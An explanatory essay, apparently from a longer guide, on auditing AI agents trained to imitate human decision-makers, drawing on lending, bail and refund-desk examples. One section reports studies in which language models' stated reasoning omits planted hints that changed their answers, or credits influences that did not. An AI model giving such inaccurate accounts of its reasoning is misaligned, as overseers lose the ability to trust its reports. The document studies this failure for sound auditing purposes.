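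If the decision can change the only available outcome, the company could run a small experiment. The approver writes down what she would decide, and the company then grants a random few percent of requests whatever she wrote. All customers in that group get the same treatment, so any remaining link between her written judgment and later complaints can't come from the decision. The company would pay for some refunds it didn't owe, and the approver might take less care if she knew her answer sometimes didn't count.

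A positive result doesn't identify the private information, but the informative pairs are a good place to look for it. The company can show the approver two tickets that she decided differently even though their records look the same, then ask whether anyone contacted her about either one.

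## Telling knowledge from favoritism and inconsistency

An approver who is asked why she treated two such tickets differently might say that one customer had a promise, that finance had frozen refunds that week, that one of the customers is her cousin, or that she has no idea. The records contain none of this, but an agent should not treat the four answers alike.

- Relevant knowledge is a fact about the case that bears on what the decision is for, such as a promise to a customer.
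- A legitimate constraint is a limit that someone with the authority to do so has placed on decisions, whatever the merits of the case. A budget freeze is an example.
- A favor is better treatment for a reason the organization would reject if it knew. Worse treatment out of dislike belongs here too.
- Inconsistency is variation that has nothing to do with the case. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes two forms: different judges decide identical cases differently, and a single judge's decisions vary with mood or the weather.

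An agent should act on relevant knowledge if it can get it, and otherwise ask. It should not reproduce favors or inconsistency. It should obey constraints, but read them from the current budget rather than from old decisions. Suppose the approver grants 60% of refunds for late delivery in a normal month and none during a three-month freeze. If demand is steady, the tickets for that year show 45% granted. An agent that copies the more common decision in those tickets will refuse all of these requests, even after the freeze ends.

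The company has to decide what counts as knowledge, favoritism or inconsistency. For example, it might treat a promise from a salesperson who had no authority to make it as a favor, or it might prefer to honor it anyway. No statistical test can settle that, but outcomes can help show which of the three explains people's decisions. If people act on knowledge, the cases they approve should turn out better than similar cases they refuse. If they are doing favors, the approved cases should turn out worse, and if they are merely inconsistent, the approved cases should turn out no better or worse.

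### Loan officers who share a background with borrowers

Bank lending is a good place to look for these patterns because loans have clear outcomes and officers often know things that aren't in the file. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and easy to pass on impersonally. Its content also doesn't depend on who collected it. Soft information lacks these qualities to some degree. By this definition, an officer's rating of an applicant's character from 1 to 5 is a number but not fully hard information, because one officer's 4 may be another's 2.

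Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016), in *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes*, studied a large state-owned bank in India with over 2,000 branches. They had loan records from 1999 to 2005 for 2.92 million borrowers, and knew the religion and official caste of each borrower and branch head. They sorted these people into nine groups, five for minority religions and four for the official castes among Hindus.

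The bank rotates its branch heads to limit corruption. The median stay was two years, and nobody could work in their home town. This let Fisman and colleagues compare lending to the same group at the same branch under heads who did and didn't belong to that group. A simple comparison of matched and unmatched borrowers would prove little, since officers might seek postings where their own group is prospering. The study also allowed for changes at each branch and for trends affecting each group in the surrounding district. Lending to a group showed no unusual trend before a new head arrived, which supports the assumption that the bank wasn't matching heads to local demand.

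When the branch head belonged to a group, that group's share of the branch's new credit rose by 6.5 percentage points. (The paper's introduction calls this a 6.5% increase in lending, but it measured a share.) The effect was about half as large when the researchers gave more weight to groups with more borrowers. Borrowers who got new loans from a head of their own group were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be over 60 days late a year later, compared with an average of 8.6%.

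Lower default is the main reason to credit information. A head who lowers the bar for his own group should end up with worse loans, and the bank held heads responsible for defaults for three years after they moved on. Several other results fit the same explanation:

- Borrowers in the head's group pledged about four rupees less collateral per 100 rupees of credit.
- Loan sizes within the group varied more, with a standard deviation 11.8% higher. A head who can tell good borrowers from bad ones has reason to treat them more differently.
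- Repayment stayed better after a head from another group took over. This counts against the possibility that heads were hiding bad loans by issuing new ones to cover the payments.

The information doesn't seem to have come from getting to know particular customers, because lending rose as soon as the new head arrived. A credit history didn't replace it either, since the effect was about as large for existing customers, whose repayment record the bank had, as for new ones. Fisman and colleagues conclude that a credit bureau would probably not remove the effect. An automated lender with complete repayment histories could therefore still lack something these officers knew.

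They also say that their data can't rule out every kind of favoritism. Their test detects only favors that worsen the officer's performance. If a head favored his own group when choosing among equally safe applicants, defaults would not rise and the test would miss it.

The same test can also point to prejudice rather than knowledge. Fisman, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Experience of communal conflicts and intergroup lending*, studied 1,779 branch managers at a large Indian bank and identified those who had grown up in towns with deadly Hindu-Muslim riots. Hindu managers with that experience lent relatively less to Muslims, and defaults by Hindu borrowers rose by 2.5 percentage points relative to defaults by Muslims. These managers also lent less to Muslims who already had a relationship with the branch, so a lack of information doesn't explain the pattern well. An agent trained on their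 decisions would learn to repeat a prejudice that in many cases began in childhood.

### When one relationship supplies both information and favor

In *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?* (2018), Fisman sums up the first study by saying that the information benefits outweigh the effects of taste-based discrimination. This describes the net effect, and a single officer can both use better information and discriminate.

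In a constructed example, 1,000 people from one community apply for loans, and their files look the same. Of these, 600 are reliable and 5% of them would default. The other 400 are unreliable and 40% of them would default. An officer from outside the community can't tell the two groups apart, so she lends to 500 people at random, and 95 of them (19%) default.

Her successor grew up in the community and knows who is reliable. He lends to all 600 reliable applicants and to 100 unreliable ones who are friends of his family. Of these borrowers, 30 reliable and 40 unreliable ones default, which is 10% of his 700 loans. Credit has gone up and default has gone down, as at the Indian bank, even though one loan in seven was a favor.

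The bank should want an agent to reproduce the 600 informed loans and leave out the favors. Behavioral cloning does neither, because the files show only that this officer approves 70% of applicants from his community. A clone will approve 70% of them at random or, if it takes the more common decision, all of them. Either way, it keeps his generosity toward the community but lacks the knowledge that made most of his approvals sound, so about 19% of its loans will default.

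The bank could separate the two by asking him what he knew about an applicant and whether he would have lent to a stranger with the same history. "She has paid her suppliers on time for ten years" can go into the file and would justify a loan to anyone, while "Her father is a friend of mine" mostly can't do either. The two can overlap, because a borrower may repay to avoid embarrassing a family friend. The friendship then predicts repayment, but the bank may still refuse to use it, since applicants without such friends would have no way to qualify.

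Shared background can also lead to misattribution without any favoritism. Fisman and colleagues point out that members of small groups seldom meet a loan officer from their own group. Even if every group were equally creditworthy, minority borrowers would have worse repayment records because fewer of them had a well-informed lender. Credit-scoring models don't account for who the lender was, so they would attribute the difference to the borrowers.

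### Outcomes the bank never sees

Judging decisions by their results is hard because of selective labels, meaning that a bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose a strict officer lends only to the 600 reliable applicants in the example. Her records show a default rate of 5% for people with this kind of file. A model trained on those outcomes would predict 5% for all 1,000 applicants, but if the bank relied on the model and lent to everyone, 19% would default. More loans from the same officer would not correct the estimate, because she would still lend only to reliable applicants.

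Comparison with a more lenient colleague can help if the bank assigns applicants to the two officers at random. Each officer then gets 1,000 applicants, with the same mix of reliable and unreliable ones. The lenient officer also lends to the 600 reliable applicants, and to 300 of the 400 unreliable ones.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 600 | 900 |
| Defaults | 30 | 150 |
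| Default rate on granted loans | 5% | 16.7% |
| Applicants whose outcome is unknown | 400 | 100 |
| Possible default rate if everyone got a loan | 3–43% | 15–25% |

The last row shows the range between assuming that none of the refused applicants would default and assuming that all of them would. The lenient officer's loans narrow the range a great deal but don't eliminate it, because nobody lent to the last 100 applicants. Loans from an officer who approved almost everyone would nearly eliminate the range.

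If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, the 300 extra loans led to 120 extra defaults, a rate of 40%, so the strict officer was evidently refusing the right people. To compare her with an agent, the bank can have the agent cancel 300 of the lenient officer's 900 loans. Because the agent sees only the identical files, it cancels at random, and the 600 loans it keeps include 100 defaults, compared with 30 for the strict officer at the same approval rate. If the officers' impressions had been worthless, all these groups would have defaulted at 19%, and an agent with any useful information in the files would have done better than the strict officer.

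The extra loans also help detect favoritism. *Racial bias in bail decisions* describes a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker, which compares outcomes between groups in marginal cases, those the decision-maker nearly decided the other way. If the extra loans to one group default at 40% and those to another at 20%, officers have probably held the second group to a stricter standard. Average default rates are less informative because one group may contain more very safe borrowers.

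### Bail judges and the model that predicted them

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses comparisons of this kind to study New York City judges, who decide whether defendants go home or to jail while awaiting trial. Jailed defendants have no chance to miss a court date, so their outcomes are missing, like those of refused borrowers. In a simulation, an algorithm trained on outcomes could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

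A second model is closer to behavioral cloning. The researchers trained it to predict the judges' own decisions from the case files, then ranked defendants by their predicted chance of release and released the same share as the judges had. This imitation did better than the judges it imitated. The researchers infer that "on net, the costs of inconsistency outweigh the gains from private information". The inference rests on four premises:

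1. The model and the judges differ only in the part of the decisions that the files don't explain. That part contains the judges' private knowledge, along with their moods and anything else that swayed them.
2. Courts assign cases to judges as if at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.
3. Defendants whom lenient judges released are a fair guide to what similar jailed defendants would have done.
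4. The outcomes in the study are the ones judges should care about.

If all four hold, removing the unexplained part improved the results, so it must have done more harm than good.

The third premise is open to doubt, because a lenient judge may also be good at spotting who is safe to release. Jailed defendants with the same files as those released would then be riskier than they appear. The fourth is also debatable. New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but a judge might also have wanted to spare someone the loss of a job. Releasing a defendant for that reason would look like a mistake in data that covers only missed court dates and crime.

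The unexplained part may also not all be noise. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that it could include a defendant's appearance, if judges give it too much weight. A judge who always distrusts a certain look is consistent, but her decisions seem erratic to someone who has only the file. The model also learned from many judges, so part of its advantage may come from averaging their different views. The model is still a better policy, but its advantage doesn't show that each judge is inconsistent.

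A result for judges as a whole does not necessarily apply to each judge. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) sets out conditions for distinguishing a decision-maker's errors from unusual preferences or private information. He applies the method to New York's judges and finds that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behavior. Because that figure is a minimum, the rest may make such mistakes too, but some may have private knowledge worth keeping.

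The bail and lending results are compatible. A bail hearing usually lasts a few minutes and involves strangers, which leaves little time to learn much that isn't on file. A loan officer who grew up among people like the applicant has far more to draw on, and so does a refund approver who takes the sales team's calls. To find out which case it resembles, an office will have to measure its own outcomes.

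### When the copy is better than the original

When the hidden influence is noise, a clone can make better decisions than the person it learned from. Suppose an approver should grant refunds only for faulty products, and the ticket reliably records whether the product was faulty. Because she is sometimes tired or distracted, she refuses 15% of the faulty-product requests and grants 15% of the others. A clone that always takes her more common decision for each type of request is right 100% of the time, compared with 85% for her. A clone that copies her proportions, randomly approving 85% of faulty-product requests and 15% of the others, is also right only 85% of the time.

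At the original refund desk, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 95% to 75% because it averaged out her knowledge of the promises. When a person's decisions reflect both knowledge and noise, the clone is more accurate than the person only if the noise lowered the person's accuracy by more than the knowledge raised it.

Averaging does nothing about a favor that follows a recorded feature, and can make it worse. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, models a recruiter who chooses between two types of candidate for a job test. Type 1 passes with probability p₁ and Type 0 with a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter gets a reward r for each candidate who passes, and a personal benefit b from choosing Type 0. A random influence η, which averages zero, shifts each choice. The recruiter therefore picks Type 1 when

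η > b − r(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose r = 1, p₁ = 60%, p₀ = 40% and b = 0.3, so the recruiter picks Type 1 only when η exceeds 0.1. If η follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, that happens in 31% of choices. A clone that always makes the recruiter's more common choice never picks Type 1, so it picks the weaker candidates 100% of the time, compared with the recruiter's 69%.

A model trained on test results would do the reverse and recommend Type 1 candidates, because the 31% of choices that went to them show that they pass more often. The recruiter's inconsistency in effect served as a small experiment. If the standard deviation of η were only 0.02, the recruiter would pick Type 1 about once in 3.5 million choices. The data would then contain almost no results for these candidates, which is the selective-labels problem again, and the model could not discover the bias. Cowgill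 concludes that training on past decisions and their outcomes can reduce bias if the decisions were noisy enough, and otherwise entrenches it. He thinks real data are unlikely to meet the conditions for removing bias completely.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses experts' agreement as a substitute for missing outcomes when they reliably decide a type of case the same way. This suits cases where experts agree because they know something, as when every loan officer refuses a known kind of fraud. But officers who share a prejudice also agree, so the method depends on having reason to believe that the agreement reflects expertise.

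### Assigning tickets to staff at random

Most offices could easily recreate the conditions of the bail study by having software assign incoming tickets at random to the approvers on duty. Suppose the refund desk inspects a returned product only after granting the refund, so it never learns whether the refused requests were justified. Random assignment gives strict and lenient approvers similar requests, so the extra products that lenient approvers take back show what strict approvers are turning away. If most of these extra products are faulty, the strict approvers are refusing too many requests. If few are, their refusals are well judged, and the company can ask them what they noticed.

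Staff would have to keep the tickets they receive, because an approver who passes awkward cases to a colleague undoes the randomization. The company would also need approvers who differ noticeably in leniency, and enough tickets for each. It could measure inconsistency directly by sending copies of some tickets to two people without telling them. Disagreement alone wouldn't prove that either was careless, since only one of them may have heard from the sales team.

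Random assignment can also remove the knowledge it is supposed to measure. An approver who has dealt with a client for years may know about standing promises that a randomly chosen colleague doesn't. The company could randomly reassign only, say, a tenth of each approver's regular clients and compare the results with the rest. If the new approvers make worse decisions, the old relationships contributed more knowledge than favoritism, and an agent that has only the tickets will probably have the same trouble as the new approvers. If they do as well or better, the company loses little by giving the agent those cases.

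## Testing which reasons an agent has learned

Before handing cases to an agent, a company can test which parts of a ticket the agent relies on, but the test won't show what the approver relied on. The two refund desks have identical tickets, so an agent trained at either one will approve premium requests and refuse standard ones, and any test on it will give the same result. The agent has learned the right reason if it was trained at the desk that favors premium customers, but the wrong one if it was trained at the desk that follows promises. To detect misattribution, a company has to find out both what the agent relies on and what the people relied on, and these require separate investigations.

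### Changing one field

The simplest test is to change one field in a past ticket and see whether the agent's decision changes. This intervenes on the agent's input, so if the decision changes reliably, the agent uses the field.

But language models also change their answers in response to edits that shouldn't matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only reworded a sentence, so the first figure is not evidence that gender mattered.

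They recommend comparing each edit with a rewording that changes about the same share of the text, because heavier rewording changes more answers. For ticket i, the comparison is

Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i′) − d(p_i, p_i″)

where p_i is the original ticket, p_i′ has the edited field and p_i″ is the reworded version. The function d measures how far the model's probabilities of approving and refusing move. If Δ_i is clearly above zero on average, the agent is sensitive to the field itself. Running the same ticket several times is not an adequate substitute. In a set of 24 comparisons, 14 edits had larger effects than the model's random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of rewording.

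Counting changed decisions can also miss small effects. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Changing the text to describe a woman cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for rewording.

Related fields can also hide a field's effect. If a refund ticket shows the contract's value, an agent may infer the tier from the value and ignore a change to the tier field. The company should then change both. If the ticket has no field for a promise, the company can't edit it, but it can add a sentence about one and see whether the agent's decision changes.

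### Hiding a field

A company can also hide a field from the agent. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options described by four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. They tested an attribute's influence either by removing it or by setting it to "medium" for both options. Setting a neutral value is useful when a blank would be a clue to the decision, as with a resolution code that is blank on every refused ticket.

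A more informative test for work records is often to train a second agent without the field and compare how well both agents match the approver on old tickets and live requests. The table applies this test to the refund desk's tier and to the resolution code that the approver enters after her decision. The code example assumes that tickets also have a field for promises.

| Agent | Agreement on old tickets | Agreement on live requests | Agreement after promises move to standard customers |
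|---|---|---|---|
| With tier | 72.5% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Without tier | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| With promise and code | 99% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| With promise only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The problem with the code shows up on the first day of live use, because the agent that uses it fits the old tickets better but does much worse on live ones. Tier looks useful on both old and live tickets until the promises change. Hiding fields therefore works well for catching by-products of a decision, but it can miss a stand-in for an unrecorded cause while circumstances stay the same.

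### Asking the agent for its reasons

Asking an agent why it approved a request takes much less work than editing hundreds of tickets, but the answer is weak evidence. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts the earlier findings. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers but didn't appear in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two models that reason at length before answering. When a planted hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

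Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, and their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A company that keeps only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgments.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, also checked whether models credit information that made no difference to their answers. They asked factual questions with a user's suggested answer, then repeated each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the repeats, and as non-influential if the model rejected it or gave the same answer in at least three.

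Of the eleven leading models tested, nine acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also acknowledged 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of those that had made no difference, so its acknowledgments revealed very little about which suggestions had influenced it.

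Training can make models better at reporting what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues trained small models on their own answers, after correcting what each answer said about its influences to match the test results. One model's accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.50 is chance. But training only on users' suggestions made models worse at reporting other influences, such as retrieved documents. An agent that learned to report one kind of influence may therefore still misreport its use of a ticket field.

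Planted hints are artificial, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the newest models increasingly resist them. It argues that models' explanations help predict their behavior. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints.

Freedman and Toni's experiment is closer to an office decision. They fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's choices, and it correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. When the language model named the most important attribute, it matched the one with the most weight in the statistical model only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model, but the explanations were clearly a less reliable guide than the choices.

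An explanation can still suggest what to test. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor a model called decisive and checking whether the model's behavior changes as its reasoning implies. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) discusses a similar check, in which a model proposes an edit that would reverse its decision. The tester should try the edit in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer, which could bias it.

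Suppose the refund agent says it approved a request because of a phone call. If the ticket doesn't mention a call and changing the tier reverses the decision, the explanation is wrong. If the agent correctly says it based its decision on the tier, the company still doesn't know what reasons the approver used.

### Comparing teams, approvers and periods

One way to investigate why people made their decisions is to check whether a pattern holds across teams, approvers and periods. If one team approves 59% of premium requests and 14% of standard ones, and another team does the reverse, tier alone can't explain both. The teams may have different policies, or something unrecorded may differ between them. If the pattern is the same everywhere, the reason may be tier, or it may be promises that salespeople everywhere make mainly to premium customers.

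*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) turns this check into a training method. The learner uses demonstrations from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for features that relate to the expert's actions in the same way in all of them. This can remove misleading features, but the method assumes no hidden confounders. With the two refund teams, it would have to discard tier and have nothing left to learn from. That would strongly suggest that something is missing from the records, but it wouldn't identify what.

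Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments*, go further and test for the hidden cause itself. Suppose a company has many branches. For two tickets i and j from the same branch, the test asks whether

tier_j ⊥ decision_i | tier_i

Once we know the tier on ticket i, the tier on ticket j should not help us predict the decision on ticket i. If it does, both tiers must carry information about something else at the branch.

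For example, suppose 60% of clients at some branches have a close relationship with their account manager, and 20% at others. Among close clients, 80% buy premium contracts, compared with 20% of other clients. Salespeople promise refunds to all close clients and nobody else, and approvers follow the promises as before. Standard requests then have a 30% chance of approval at the first group of branches and 10% at the second. The first group also has more premium clients, so a premium request from a branch raises the expected approval rate for its standard requests, which wouldn't happen if approvers went only by tier.

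The test assumes that whatever makes the customer mix vary between branches is unrelated to whatever makes approvers more or less generous, and the company can't fully check this. If headquarters sends lenient approvers to branches with many premium customers, the test can give a false alarm. It also needs many branches, because each one supplies only one pair of tickets to each round of the test. Karlsson and Krijthe combine many rounds to get more out of the data, but in their simulations the chance of detection still depended heavily on the number of environments (here, branches).

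Their follow-up, *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), fits two statistical models in each environment, one for the treatment (here, tier) and one for the outcome (here, approval). It then tests whether the two models' parameters vary together across environments. This test detected confounding more often, but it gave false alarms when the models had the wrong form. They warn that a positive result may only mean that the independence assumption is false.

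Other methods need different data. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) proposes a test that works within a single environment. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) combines data from sites that ran an experiment with data from sites that didn't, which would suit a company that raffled premium upgrades at some of its branches. In simulations without confounding, this second test gave somewhat too many false alarms when samples were small.

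### Deciding old cases again from the record

A more direct test is to have staff decide old cases again using only what the agent would see. If they contradict the original decisions more often than their ordinary inconsistency would explain, the records probably lack information that affected those decisions.

For *The Bellmon Report* (1982), the US Social Security Administration ran a version of this test on 1,000 disability cases that judges had decided after meeting the claimants. Staff edited the hearing transcripts to remove all evidence from the claimants' appearances, but kept the testimony of expert witnesses. Then 48 other judges, chosen to be about as lenient as the original ones, decided the cases from the files. The original judges had granted benefits in 63% of the cases, and the new judges did so in 46%.

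The drop suggests that meeting claimants affected the decisions, but the Social Security Administration cautions that taking part in a study may have changed how the judges decided. The comparison also lacks a group of judges who got the unedited transcripts, and another part of the study shows why such a group would help. An appeals body, also without meeting claimants, reviewed files from a larger sample under the same standards as the judges. It rejected 37% of the claims that judges had granted and granted 21% of those they had rejected. Even when the appeals body and the judge both granted benefits, they often disagreed about the reason.

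The same person can also judge the same case differently the second time. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, trainees who assessed the same written emergency twice chose the same urgency level only 74% of the time. Written cases can add to this inconsistency. Participants in *An interrater reliability study on the Gothenburg obstetric triage system* said that bleeding and pain were hard to judge on paper.

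The two refund desks show how much the comparison matters. The first row of the table gives each desk's ordinary inconsistency, assuming two approvers who work the same way and hear the same calls.

| How often two decisions on the same request differ | Desk that follows promises | Desk that favors premium customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both made under normal conditions | 9.5% | 36% |
| One made under normal conditions, one from the ticket alone | 27.5–36.5% | 36% |

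In the second row, the lower figure for the first desk applies if staff guess by tier, and the higher figure applies if they refuse everything. With tickets alone, disagreement could be about 36% at both desks. Only the comparison with normal conditions shows that context is missing at the first desk, while the approvers at the second are simply inconsistent.

This test can't distinguish a promise from a favor, because the ticket records neither. The original approver may remember a case, so it is safer to ask her colleagues or wait until she has forgotten it. The form should let people answer "can't tell from this ticket" and say what they would need to know, because that may reveal more than a forced guess.

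### Running the agent silently beside staff

In a silent run, the agent decides live cases at the same time as staff, but nobody sees or acts on its decisions. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found that the patients' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

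Silent trials in healthcare still vary a good deal in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terminology and no formal guidance for them. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early result linked to the outcome the hospital cares about, which can show how a model performs under real conditions without affecting care.

The company could supplement its work records with interviews. Soon after each disagreement between the agent and the approver, someone would ask the approver whether anyone had contacted her about the request and what else she knew. The interviewer should also ask about some of the decisions on which they agreed, because the agent may have reached the same decision for a different reason.

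A silent run does not show what happens once the agent's own actions shape later cases. For example, an agent that relies on the escalation tag would appear to work, because staff still tag urgent tickets during the run. The run also would not reveal whether the agent treats its own approvals as evidence of promises, because the histories it sees contain only the approver's decisions.

### An audit of the refund agent

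Suppose the company audits the refund agent with 200 old tickets, half of them premium. It first swaps the tier on every ticket, and the agent reverses all 200 decisions. Rewording the tickets changes no decisions, so the agent clearly relies on tier.

Next, the company gives the tickets back to the approver with her decisions removed. She says she can't decide without knowing whether anyone made a promise. When the company insists, she refuses every ticket, which contradicts 73 of her original decisions. Two approvers who hear the same calls would normally differ on about 19. The auditor can also show her a ticket with the tier changed, as in the expert queries that de Haan and colleagues proposed, and she says the change makes no difference to her.

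The company then runs the agent silently on 200 new requests. The agent disagrees with the approver on 55 of them, including 41 premium requests that she refused and 14 standard requests that she granted. In interviews, she says she had heard of no promise for about 38 of the 41 refused requests, and she mentions calls for 9 or 10 of the 14 granted ones. She also mentions calls for 57 of the 59 premium requests that she and the agent both approved. The sales team's own list of promises confirms her account, as in the statistical audit described earlier.

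The company now knows that the agent decides by tier and the approver by promises. The few decisions that the calls don't explain are mistakes in this example, but in a real office some might have another unrecorded reason, so the interviewer should ask about them too.

The agent should now ask the sales team whether a promise exists before it decides. If the sales team always knows, the agent will be right every time. If the company saved effort by having the agent ask only about premium requests and refuse standard ones, the agent would be right 95% of the time at first, but only 70% after promises moved to standard customers, because it would still be using tier to guess where the promises are.

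If the sales team doesn't reply, the agent should pass the request to the approver and say what it couldn't find out. It should record any reply on the ticket before deciding, so the company can repeat the first test with the new field. Adding a confirmed promise should now turn a refusal into an approval, and changing the tier should make no more difference than rewording the ticket.
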